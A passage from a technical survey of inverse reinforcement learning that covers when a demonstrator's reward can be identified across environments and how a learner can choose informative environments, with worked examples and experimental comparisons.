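No method based on yes-or-no answers can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer answers. N answers can form at most 2^N patterns, and the learner returns one estimate for each pattern. An estimate is accurate enough only for rewards in a cube around it with sides of length 2ε. The possible rewards fill a cube with sides of length 2 and one dimension for each of the |S| − 1 test states, so covering it takes at least (1/ε)^(|S| − 1) estimates, and N must be at least (|S| − 1)·log₂(1/ε). The algorithm makes full use of every answer, and it needs few demonstrations only because each one provides many answers.

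This advantage disappears if a demonstration is only a single trajectory. In the 2017 environment, a person who starts in B either stays there or goes to s_ref, so she never visits another test state. Each trajectory gives one answer, so the example with 101 states takes 700 trajectories even if the learner picks every starting state. Random starts require more trajectories because some states come up repeatedly before others appear at all. Seeing each of the 100 test states at least once takes about 519 trajectories on average.

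Amin and Singh's algorithm also needs more demonstrations when it observes single trajectories instead of full policies. For 101 states, full policies require at most 14 environments for the contests and 6 for the gambles. Single trajectories require a separate demonstration for each of the 199 contests and 594 gambles. A different layout might lead one trajectory past several choices, but the rewards and delays along the way would then affect each comparison.

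Amin and Singh wrote that observing a full policy is too much to assume in many settings. Villin and colleagues describe the 2017 result as one for a learner that sees the expert's policy in each task, and they work with sampled trajectories instead. The number of states matters again when the learner does not choose the tasks, because an adversary can then ask about one state at a time. Amin and colleagues use such an adversary to prove their lower bound on mistakes.

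### What the algorithms take for granted

Both algorithms rely on dynamics that few real environments have. The learner in the 2017 algorithm designs its environment only once, but the person must be able to stay in any state indefinitely and to reach s_ref from anywhere in one step. A driver, for example, cannot stay halfway through overtaking a truck. In Amin and Singh's simulated mazes, the learner can build walls, but it cannot let the agent move from a bottom corner to a top one in a single action. Suppose the person must pass through a state x, where she cannot stay, to get from s to s_ref. Moving is then worth (1 − γ)·(θ⋆(x) + R(x)) instead of 0. Her choice then depends on two unknown rewards, so the learner cannot tell which half of the interval for s to discard. The 2016 algorithm also needs new dynamics in every round, with probabilities set as precisely as the desired accuracy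 requires.

Free choice of the task reward R does not make up for uninformative dynamics. Amin and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment in which every policy has the same occupancy. Every policy is then optimal whatever R is, so the learner can infer nothing about the shared reward from the human's behavior.

The 2017 search also depends on the learner being free to choose the task reward R. If R is always zero, the learner finds out only whether each state is better or worse than s_ref, however many tasks it sets. If R can range only from −0.5 to 0.5, the learner cannot test thresholds above 0.5, so it can narrow the value of a state worth 0.8 only to between 0.5 and 1. The person must also give R exactly the weight that the learner assumes. If she cares only half as much about the task, she maximizes θ⋆ + R/2. In state B from the example, she is then indifferent at R = −0.6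 rather than −0.3, and the learner wrongly concludes that B is worth 0.6, which is consistent with all her answers.

The demonstrations must also cover every test state. If the person never starts in s, her occupancy of s is 0 whatever she would have done there. The learner would mistake this for a decision to leave and discard the upper half of the interval without evidence.

Exact optimality matters because a binary search never revisits an earlier answer. Suppose that in the third task of the example the person mistakenly leaves B, although staying is worth 0.05 more. The learner concludes that B is worth at most 0.25. Her later answers are all correct, but they can only move the estimate up toward 0.25, so the error never falls below 0.05. In general, if none of these choices is worse than the best option by more than δ, the final error is at most δ + ε. A small mistake therefore does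 little harm, but one wrong choice between options of very different value can ruin the estimate for that state. The learner cannot detect the mistake, because a binary search never asks a question whose answer follows from earlier ones. Robinson and colleagues' list does contain such questions, but the survey software blocked contradictory answers.

Systematic errors also affect the gambles. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured how people value three imperfect states of health, using both the standard gamble and a method that asks how much lifetime they would give up for better health. The two methods gave different values for the same state. Participants showed considerable loss aversion, weighing losses more than equal gains, and considerable probability weighting, treating chances as larger or smaller than they are. When the researchers corrected for these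 effects and for how people value additional years of life, the methods no longer differed significantly.

A demonstrator who misjudges probabilities would mislead Amin and Singh's learner. Suppose she treats a 75 percent chance as if it were 65 percent. State A, worth 2/3 to her, then seems better than the gamble with p = 0.75, so she stays in A, and the learner wrongly infers that A is worth more than 0.75. Repeating the test would not help, because she would make the same choice every time. The 2017 algorithm avoids errors from probability weighting because its only random event, the draw of the starting state, happens before she chooses. Loss aversion could still distort its results, since many of its task rewards are negative.

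Neither algorithm needs to know the discount factor γ. Each choice takes effect at the next step and leads to a destination where the person can remain, so γ affects both options equally and drops out of the comparison. γ matters when one destination is farther away than the other. In the maze where the agent chose y over the more distant x, for example, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise the lower bound on y from 21 to 48 percent of x.

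Amin and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 relies on a strong assumption, and Amin and Singh considered it unrealistic to let the learner choose any task. They valued the 2016 result because it shows that a learner that can run its own experiments can determine the reward to any desired precision, up to behavioral equivalence. For practical use, they turned to a learner that must choose from a limited set of environments.

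## How different the environments must be when nobody chooses them

A learner often cannot choose the environments. It may have records of one driver in two cities, or of a firm's investments before and after a change in the market. Whether such records identify the reward depends on how the environments differ. The main results assume a demonstrator who acts partly at random, because her action probabilities carry more information than a list of optimal actions. They also let the reward depend on both the state and the action, written r(s, a), so the learner must also rule out potential shaping.

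### What random choices reveal

An entropy-regularized demonstrator maximizes her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions. At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of her action probabilities, −Σₐ π(a|s)·log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The number λ is her temperature. Let v(s) be the most she can expect from state s onward, bonuses included, and let

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

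be the value of taking action a first, where the sum runs over next states s′. Her best policy is then

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/λ),

as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain. She takes every action with some positive probability, and for any two actions a and b,

λ·log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

If λ is 1 and the random demonstrator takes action a three times as often as b, then a is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more to her. A perfectly optimal demonstrator would take a every time, whether it was worth 1.1 more or 0.001 more, so the learner would get only inequalities from her choices instead of equations. As λ falls toward 0, the random demonstrator's behavior approaches the optimal one's, and the learner loses this advantage.

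### What one environment leaves open

Rearranging the formula for the policy gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·v(s′).

A learner that knows the temperature and the environment, and has watched for long enough, knows everything on the right except v. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy gives no information about v. For any choice of one number v(s) per state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has those numbers as its values. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The reward has |S|·|A| entries, where |A| is the number of actions. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy contains only |S|·(|A| − 1) independent numbers, which leaves |S| unknowns undetermined.

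The ambiguity exists because Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. The person may take an action because she likes it or because of where it leads.

If the reward depends only on the state, as θ⋆ does, no action is rewarded for its own sake, and a single environment can be enough. Each action a has a matrix of transition probabilities, Pᵃ. Subtracting each of the other actions' matrices from one action's matrix and stacking the results gives a larger matrix. The learner can recover a state reward up to a constant when this larger matrix has rank |S| − 1, so the actions must shift the next state in enough independent ways.

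### Two environments, two unknown value functions

For rewards that depend on the action, the learner needs a second environment. The reward is the same in both, so it can equate the two formulas:

λ·log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁·Σ P₁(s′|s, a)·v₁(s′) = λ·log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂·Σ P₂(s′|s, a)·v₂(s′).

Each state-action pair gives one such equation, and the unknowns are the 2|S| values in v₁ and v₂. The equations can never determine them all, because adding a constant c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) in every state and leaves the equations satisfied. The rank of the system is therefore at most 2|S| − 1.

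Rolland, Viano and colleagues prove in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if a certain matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the highest rank it can have. The matrix has one block of rows for each action a, consisting of I − γ₁P₁ᵃ and I − γ₂P₂ᵃ side by side, where I is the identity matrix.

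Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition a year earlier but gave no simple way to check it. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the condition fails when shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment produces the same altered reward as shaping it with another, non-trivial potential in the second. The altered reward then fits both policies.

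The theorem assumes that the environments share their states, actions and reward, and that the learner knows the temperature, the dynamics, the discount factors and the demonstrator's complete policy in each environment. If no single reward could have produced both policies, the equations have no solution, so the learner can sometimes detect that its model of the demonstrator is wrong.

Adding a known task reward R does not help to meet the condition. It subtracts R₁ from one side of the equation and R₂ from the other, which changes the known numbers but not the matrix. The 2017 search could rely on R alone because it dealt with state rewards and an optimal demonstrator. With the random demonstrator, only the shaping cannot be determined, and shaping does not change any choice, whatever R is.

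Most pairs of environments without special structure seem to meet the condition. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often a move went astray (40 percent of the time versus 20 percent). Changing only the discount factor was also enough in that grid.

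### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, "aim for A" and "aim for B". Each action sometimes fails, with a probability that does not depend on the current state. Let γ = 0.8 and λ = 1. One person gets a reward of 1 for every step that begins in B, whichever action she takes. Another gets a reward of 0.32 whenever she aims for B, in either state.

| Environment | Chance of B after aiming for A | Chance of B after aiming for B | How often the person who likes B aims for it | How often the person who likes aiming for B does so |
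|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2 | 0.6 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Drift | 0.4 | 0.8 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Control | 0.2 | 0.8 | 61.8% | 57.9% |
| Near copy | 0.2 | 0.61 | 58.1% | 57.9% |

Changing only the effect of aiming for B in Base, as Control does, is enough to distinguish the two people, whereas Drift changes every transition probability and does not help to tell them apart.

The equations explain the difference. Each person aims for B equally often from both states, so the gap v(B) − v(A) must be the same in every environment. Call it w. Let d be the extra reward for the act of aiming for B, and let g be the amount by which aiming for B raises the chance of getting there. The formula for the reward then gives

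d = log(odds of aiming for B) − 0.8·g·w.

For the person who likes B, the logarithm is 0.32 in Base and 0.48 in Control. The learner gets d = 0.32 − 0.32w from Base and d = 0.48 − 0.48w from Control, and the only solution is w = 1 and d = 0, which is correct. Drift gives the same equation as Base, so if the learner has only those two environments, every point on that line fits, including w = 0 and d = 0.32, which describes the other person. The matrix for Base and Control has rank 3, as the theorem requires for two states, while the matrix for Base and Drift has rank 2.

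The important quantity in this family of environments is g, the person's influence over where she ends up. Drift pushes her toward B by the same amount whatever she does, so g stays at 0.4.

### What the person cannot influence

Some environments contain a part that no action affects, such as the weather or a stock market. Rolland and colleagues call this part an exogenous variable if its next value depends only on its present one. They prove that when there is such a variable, no number of environments can identify the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each. A farmer may hate rain, but she can't change how much falls, so any amount of dislike fits her behavior.

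This ambiguity is harmless as long as she cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask when every reward that fits two environments leads to an optimal policy in a third. The third environment adds |S| unknown values to the system. The reward transfers exactly when adding this environment also raises the system's rank by |S|, which means a demonstration there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In the two-state example, rewards learned from Base and Drift transfer to any environment in which g is 0.4, but not to Control.

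Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid of 400 states where a random wind pushed the agent. Demonstrations under four different wind distributions did not identify the reward, and adding more did not narrow it further, but the recovered reward still produced the right policy under a new wind. In a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks, two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The condition for transfer still held for a third environment, where the shocks were 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the first two. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same two environments identified it exactly.

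### Why nearly equal environments are not enough

The near copy in the table satisfies the rank condition, because g is 0.41 there instead of 0.4. A learner that knew the policies perfectly could identify the reward as well with the near copy as with Control. With finite data, though, the near copy is almost useless, because the learner has to see about 250,000 choices there before the two people's behavior differs by two standard errors, compared with about 650 in Control.

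The estimate of w has the same problem. It equals the difference between the two environments' log-odds divided by 0.8 times the difference in g. If sampling noise shifts the difference in log-odds by 0.01, the estimate of w is off by 0.06 when the learner combines Base with Control and by 1.25 when it combines Base with the near copy. The true value is 1, so an error of 1.25 could make the estimate negative and lead the learner to conclude that the person prefers A.

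Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case of this kind. The demonstrator likes one of two states. Her actions have no effect in one environment, and in the other, one action has a small effect in one state. The rank condition holds no matter how small this effect is. But a reward with the opposite sign makes her behavior exactly optimal in the first environment and nearly optimal in the second, so a learner with limited data could easily infer it. An agent that planned with this reward elsewhere would avoid the state she likes.

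Their remedy is to measure how different two environments are. The changes to the reward that cannot be detected from behavior in an environment have the form v(s) − γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·v(s′), and they form an |S|-dimensional subspace. The learner can confuse rewards that differ in a direction close to both environments' subspaces. Principal angles measure how close the subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among the directions perpendicular to those already used, until none are left.

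The smallest angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The next smallest, ψ, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. The value of ψ between Base and each other environment in the table is 0° for Drift, 0.4° for the near copy and 7.9° for Control.

Suppose the learner finds a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior in each of the two environments falls short of optimal by at most ε̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent planning with this reward loses at most

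ε = C·ε̂ / sin²(ψ/2)

in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, where C does not depend on the angle. With the same C, the guarantee for the near copy is about 360 times weaker than the one for Control.

The constant C can be very large because, for an entropy-regularized demonstrator, it contains the factor exp(2r_max/(λ(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest possible reward. If r_max = λ = 1 and γ = 0.8, this factor alone is about 22,000. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large and that they have proved only a sufficient condition. The angle is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting an actual loss.

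Their simulation supports using the angle between environments that way. Two demonstrators crossed a grid, one with wind from the north and the other with wind from the east (or toward them; only the difference in direction matters). The researchers varied the wind's strength and the number of demonstrations, from 1,000 to a million. Stronger wind widened the angle between the two environments, and the learned reward then came closer to the true one. It also worked better in two new settings, one with a southerly wind and one with no wind but with the actions' effects rearranged.

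If there is only one environment to learn from, it helps if the new environment is similar. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss in a new environment by a quantity that grows with the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one. All the angles are small when the transition probabilities are nearly the same, but Drift shows that large changes in the probabilities can also leave the largest angle at zero.

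Errors in the dynamics can also make the rank condition misleading. If a learner estimates the dynamics of two identical environments from separate samples, noise will make the estimates differ slightly, and the matrix may wrongly pass the test. Rolland and colleagues guard against this by checking the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how strongly the equations respond to the change in v₁ and v₂ that affects them least, other than a constant. If each estimated transition matrix is within e of the true one, the true environments satisfy the condition whenever this singular value exceeds e·√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor.

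### Finite demonstrations and unvisited states

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm that is guaranteed to find a suitable reward from sampled trajectories, if the number of trajectories from each environment grows in proportion to 1/ε̂². By that guarantee, matching Control's accuracy with the near copy would take about 130,000 times as many trajectories (360 squared). The direct calculation above gave a factor of about 400.

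A newer analysis by Villin and colleagues scales more like the direct calculation. It measures an environment's information about each direction of the reward by how strongly the demonstrator's policy responds to a change in that direction. This information adds up over demonstrations, and the squared error in a direction shrinks in inverse proportion to the total, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds only once the learner has enough information about every direction that the available environments can reveal. If the environments are used in rotation, reaching that point takes longer the less they reveal about the least visible direction. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the temperature. Their learner picks its environments, but the error bound also holds for a fixed sequence.

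All of these results need some assumption about which states the demonstrations cover. Cao and colleagues assume that a person can get from any state to any other. A demonstrator who takes every action with positive probability then keeps returning to every state, so the learner eventually knows her whole policy. Rolland and colleagues start from complete policies, so they need no separate assumption about coverage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require every policy to spend some minimum share of its time in every state, which random starting states can ensure, and C grows with the inverse square of that minimum. Villin and colleagues allow states that nobody can reach and count the rewards there as unidentifiable.

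Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has demonstrations from only one environment, such as a closed test track, but must plan for another, such as city streets. More than one reward fits the demonstrations, so the learner selects one by convention. It picks an "anchor" policy and fixes the average reward of that policy's actions in each state, which leaves exactly one reward that fits.

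Hao and colleagues mainly study how errors in this reward affect the plan. The simplest method estimates the reward from the test track and then treats it as known. They instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes the largest effect of errors in the test-track equations. They prove error bounds for finite samples and test the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment. Their main analysis treats the demonstrator's action probabilities as known, and they extend it to estimated probabilities.

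The joint method needs broader coverage in return. Both methods need street data that covers the situations the best street policy would reach, and track data that covers the situations the anchor policy would reach. The joint method also needs the track data to cover the situations the best street policy would reach. If the best route through the city crosses a busy junction, for example, the track must have a busy junction too.

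More data cannot correct a wrong anchor. Suppose a learner watches the person who likes B only in Base, and anchors the reward by assuming that the two actions' rewards average zero in each state. The only reward that fits is −0.16 for aiming for A and +0.16 for aiming for B. This describes the other person, up to a constant. If the two actions later swapped their effects, the person who likes B would switch to aiming for A most of the time, but an agent with the learned reward would keep aiming for B.

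## Choosing informative environments from a limited set

Many learners can choose their environments, but only from a limited set. They fall between a learner that can build any environment, and so can find the reward by binary search, and one that has no choice and depends on its environments differing enough. For example, a laboratory might have twenty versions of a test course but only enough of an expert's time for ten demonstrations, so it has to choose which versions to use.

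Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing environments. Under most of them, the learner picks an environment from its list, observes a demonstration, updates its inference about the reward, and picks again. The rules differ in their definition of an informative environment.

### Three forks

A small example shows how the rules can disagree. A person stands at a fork and settles permanently in one of two places, so the value of each choice is the reward of the place where she ends up. The learner knows that A is worth 0. From earlier demonstrations, it also knows that the reward b of place B is between −0.04 and 0.04 and that the reward c of place C is between −0.2 and 1. It considers all values in these ranges equally likely. Its list contains three environments:

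- At fork B, she chooses between A and B.
- At the slippery fork, she chooses between A and an attempt to reach B, which succeeds half the time and otherwise takes her to A.
- At fork C, she chooses between A and C.

| | Share of rewards certain to go | Expected loss of the best guess | Information gain after one try each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork B | 1/2 | 0.010 | 0.8 |
| Slippery fork | 1/2 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
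| Fork C | 1/6 | 0.017 | 1.0 |

Each column belongs to one of the three rules below, and a learner picks the environment with the highest number in its column.

### Removing as many rewards as possible

Amin and Singh measure what the learner still doesn't know by the volume of the consistent set. A reward function is a point with one coordinate per state, so the consistent set is a region of space, and each demonstration removes part of it. For each environment on its list, the learner considers every reward still in the set and every policy that would be optimal for that reward, and calculates how much volume a demonstration of that policy would remove. It then picks the environment where the smallest of these amounts is largest.

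At fork B, an optimal demonstrator's choice reveals the sign of b, so it rules out half the set either way. At fork C, her going to A would rule out five sixths of the set, but her going to C would rule out only one sixth. The learner therefore picks fork B or the slippery fork, which are equally good by this measure.

This method is greedy because it looks only one step ahead. Greedy methods can go badly wrong, but it helps here that the removed volume is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Each demonstration rules out a fixed set of rewards. The later it comes, the more of those rewards have already been ruled out, so the less it can add. For example, the slippery fork removes nothing after fork B.

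Suppose that the best possible strategy is certain to remove a volume OPT from the set with n environments, and that the greedy learner has so far removed less. Some n environments would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, their separate contributions at this point add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them must close 1/n of it. Amin and Singh prove that this still holds when the learner doesn't know in advance what the demonstrator will do. Each greedy step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/n, and after B steps the gap is at most OPT·e^(−B/n). To get within ε of the best strategy, the greedy learner needs at most

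B = n·ln(V/ε)

environments, where V is the volume of all the rewards considered possible at the start.

Amin and Singh describe a greedy learner as needing more environments than the best strategy by up to a logarithmic factor, which can be large. The volume V grows exponentially with the number of states, so its logarithm grows in proportion to that number. In their experiment, each of 100 states has a reward between −10 and 10, so V = 20^100 and ln V is about 300. With ε = 1, under the theorem's bound, the greedy learner may need up to about 3,000 environments to match what the best strategy does with 10.

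A larger ε makes the factor smaller but the guarantee much weaker. If ε is 1 percent of V, the factor is only 4.6. In 100 dimensions, though, a cube with 1 percent of the original volume has sides of 19.1 instead of 20, so the learner could remove 99 percent of the possible rewards and still know almost nothing about any single state's reward.

Volume also doesn't measure how much a mistake about the reward would matter. The learner in the example goes to fork B to find out the sign of a reward that is worth at most 0.04 either way. Amin and Singh allow the learner to replace volume with any prior distribution over rewards, but this changes how likely each reward is, not how much the learner would lose by getting it wrong.

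### Testing where the best guess would lose most

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where uncertainty about the reward leads to the largest expected loss. The learner has a probability distribution over rewards and, for each environment on the list, finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under that distribution. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this smallest expected loss is highest.

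Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average reward. Its expected loss is the average, over all candidate rewards, of the best possible value minus the policy's value.

At fork B, the average of b is 0, so A and B look equally good. Since b could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.04, either choice loses 0.01 on average. At the slippery fork, the stakes are half as large. At fork C, the average of c is 0.4, so the learner would go to C. That would probably be right, but it could lose up to 0.2 if c is negative, so the expected loss is about 0.017. The learner therefore picks fork C, which has the largest expected loss but comes last under the volume rule.

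This rule doesn't use demonstrations on rewards that make no difference to behavior in any available environment. The learner can also use it to decide when to stop, because Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the expected loss is zero in every environment on the list, the average reward gives an optimal policy in all of them. They don't prove how many demonstrations are needed to reach zero expected loss.

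The paper gives two algorithms for applying the rule. For small problems, the learner uses Bayesian inference to sample from the distribution over rewards. For large or continuous problems, where sampling is impractical, it estimates one reward from each environment demonstrated so far and treats these estimates as equally likely. It also estimates a single reward from all the demonstrations together, then looks for the environment where planning with this joint reward does worst according to the separate estimates.

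The second algorithm uses disagreement between estimates as a substitute for uncertainty. But the estimates can also disagree because the estimation method is unreliable, and Kleine Buening and colleagues found the method unstable.

### Measuring information from a random demonstrator

Villin and colleagues assume an entropy-regularized demonstrator with a known temperature λ. An optimal demonstrator would reveal nothing new by repeating a choice, unless she was indifferent between the options. Because an entropy-regularized demonstrator chooses partly at random, each repetition reveals more, so the learner has to decide how often to use each environment as well as which ones to use.

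The method uses a curvature matrix H for each environment, which measures how strongly the demonstrator's policy responds to a change in the reward in each direction.

When every state-action pair has its own unknown reward, the matrix H can be computed from expected visits to each pair. At each step of a trajectory, the learner takes the number of future visits it expects to each pair after the demonstrator's action and subtracts the number it expected before she acted. Adding up these differences along the trajectory gives a vector, A. H is the average of A·Aᵀ over her trajectories, divided by λ. If her choices never affect how often she visits some part of the environment, the entries of A for that part are zero, and H contains no information about it.

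At a simple fork, the matrix has only one nonzero entry. If she picks the uncertain place with probability p, a demonstration gives p(1 − p)/λ units of information about its reward. This is largest at p = 1/2, when she is undecided. If she almost always makes the same choice, the learner can tell which place is better but finds out very little about how much better it is.

Suppose λ = 0.2 and the learner has tried each fork once, estimating b at 0 and c at 0.4. Fork B gives 1.25 units of information about b, the slippery fork gives 0.31 units about b, and fork C gives 0.52 units about c. The learner has therefore collected 1.56 units about b but only 0.52 about c. The next choice depends on how much a new demonstration adds to what the learner already has, so fork B is not necessarily the best choice, even though it gives the most information per demonstration.

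The information gain of an environment measures this. If M is the sum of the curvature matrices for all demonstrations so far, the gain is the largest value of

(v · Hv) / (v · Mv)

over all directions v that the list can reveal. Fork C doubles the information about c, so its gain is 1, and the learner picks it. From then on, if its estimates stay about the same, it alternates between forks B and C. It never returns to the slippery fork, where the gain is always a quarter of that at fork B.

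#### Why there is a warm-up

The curvature matrix depends on how the demonstrator behaves, and therefore on the reward the learner is trying to find. A learner with a bad estimate of this reward can misjudge which environments are informative, so Villin and colleagues divide the procedure into two phases. During a warm-up, the learner cycles through all the available dynamics until it has enough information in every direction they can reveal. In the second phase, it estimates the reward, computes the gains from this estimate, and chooses the dynamics with the largest gain. It updates the estimate after every demonstration.

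After the warm-up, the loss in any environment on the list is at most its information gain multiplied by a known error bound for the reward, so the learned reward might still do badly only where the gain is high. Choosing a high-gain environment adds a lot of information. This can't go on for long because the total grows only gradually, so the largest gain must fall.

The resulting guarantee is that the loss in every available environment is at most of order

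d⋆·d / N,

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of trajectories. Here d is the number of independent directions that the list can reveal, and d⋆ is a related quantity that also grows with the randomness of the transitions. The formula assumes that the warm-up takes up at most half the demonstrations and that the learner doesn't request too many from one environment before choosing again.

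The loss falls as 1/N even though the error in the reward falls only as 1/√N. A small error in the reward changes the demonstrator's optimal policy by a similarly small amount, and the loss from a small departure from the optimum is roughly proportional to the square of its size. Halving the error in the reward therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter.

The number of available dynamics, |P|, doesn't appear in the formula. Adding twenty more slippery forks to the list would lengthen the warm-up, but the learner would then stop choosing them. A learner that kept cycling through the list would spend 21 of every 23 demonstrations on slippery forks. Villin and colleagues can guarantee only a loss of order d⋆·|P|/N for cycling when a single environment is informative and the rest are redundant.

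By these bounds, active choice is better only if |P| is larger than d. The paper's first experiment has 10 dynamics, 20 states and 5 actions. A policy contains 20 × (5 − 1) = 80 independent numbers, so even one fully explored environment reveals about 80 directions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why active choice did better than cycling in that experiment.

Theory and practice differ even more on the length of the warm-up. With the experiment's settings (trajectories of 100 steps and a temperature of 0.05), the theorem's condition would require more than a billion demonstrations before the active phase could begin, but the experiment used about 33. Villin and colleagues call the condition conservative and treat the warm-up's length as a setting to tune.

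Sometimes the learner can't alternate between analysis and demonstrations, perhaps because the expert is available for only one day. It can then choose the whole sequence of environments in advance by computing the curvature matrices for a demonstrator who acts completely at random. The long-run rate still doesn't depend on the number of dynamics, but the guarantee is looser.

#### Directions that the list cannot reveal

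Choosing environments well can't make up for a list that lacks informative ones. If the person later comes to a fork between A and a new place D, her choices at the other three forks won't help the learner predict what she does. For an environment that isn't on the list, Villin and colleagues' bound has a second term, a bias for the directions that none of the available dynamics reveals. The bias depends on how much those directions affect behavior in the new environment and on how large the rewards can be. More demonstrations from the same list don't reduce it, but it disappears if the list reveals every direction that matters in the new environment.

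#### Two related rules

Villin and colleagues also mention two other rules for choosing dynamics. Nitschke and colleagues, in *AMBER* (2024), choose the environment that maximizes the entropy of the demonstrator's behavior, which measures how varied that behavior is. Bajgar and colleagues, in *Toward information theoretic active inverse reinforcement learning* (2024), maximize the expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward.

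For an optimal demonstrator at the three forks, these two ideas are equivalent. Her choice provides one bit at fork B and at the slippery fork, but only 0.65 bits at fork C, where the learner can already guess what she will choose. With a random demonstrator, the two ideas can differ. If the learner already knew that b was exactly 0, the random demonstrator's behavior at fork B would still be as varied as possible, but it would contain no new information.

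### What the experiments found

Amin and Singh tested the volume rule in mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, where the learner could put up walls. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the others had none. The learner had to find these squares and work out that the small rewards were a tenth of the large one. In the main comparison, it saw the agent's full policy in each maze.

Because the exact greedy choice was too hard to compute, the learner drew 10 random mazes in each round, along with 1,000 rewards from the consistent set, and used these samples to estimate how much volume each maze would remove. The volume rule leaves a set of rewards at the end, so the learner picked one with an extended version of Ng and Russell's heuristic.

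The error was the largest mistake about any square, averaged over 20 simulations. After 25 rounds, it was 0.27 for the greedy learner and 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy learner reached the random method's final error after 16 rounds. With only one maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of 100 mazes and the best setting of the heuristic.

An error of 0.97 is almost as large as one of the small rewards, so the learner could miss such a reward. With an error of 0.27, the learner can tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 0. The greedy learner was still improving at the end, while the random methods seemed to have stalled. But each greedy choice was only the best of 10 random mazes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the exact rule would do.

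Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested their rule in a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1. The learner could move obstacles and saw two trajectories per maze. In the first maze, the demonstrator went to the nearest goal. The learner then chose layouts that led her to other goals, and after three rounds it had found all three goals and most of the lava. Neither repeated demonstrations in the first maze nor demonstrations in random mazes revealed all the goals. In a second version of the task, random mazes still hadn't revealed all three goals after more rounds. These are illustrative runs, not averages over many trials.

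The larger experiment used a continuous maze and simulated robots. For each task, the researchers made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the robots' bodies. Every method learned from 50 demonstrations. Those that used several environments had 10 environments in the maze task and 5 in each robot task, always starting with the unmodified one. The table gives average performance in the test environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

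| | Chosen environments | Random environments | Unmodified environment only | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning from several environments helped in every task except the maze, where several randomly chosen environments did about as well as a single one. Using a rule to choose the environments made less difference. Random choice did at least as well as the rule with HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated running robots. The rule did better in the maze and with Swimmer, a snake-like robot, but by less than two standard errors.

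Swimmer also shows that learning a reward isn't always worthwhile. Copying the expert's actions in the unmodified environment scored 130, far above the score for any learned reward, because the same swimming motion worked under all the changes in physics.

Villin and colleagues compared their rule with this earlier one in small random environments, giving each method 100 trajectories. They built several kinds of lists of 10 dynamics each, using principal angles to measure how similar the dynamics were. When all the dynamics on a list revealed the same information, every method did about equally well. On "uniformly diverse" lists, any two dynamics were about equally different, while "arbitrarily diverse" lists included some near-duplicates and others that differed more from the rest. The next table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20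 runs.

| | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Information gain, with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Expected loss (the 2024 rule) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One fixed environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

On the uniformly diverse lists, using more than one environment mattered most, and cycling through them worked almost as well as choosing them actively. Careful choice mattered when the list was uneven, because cycling wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates. The active learner mostly used dynamics similar to many others and one that was very different from the rest.

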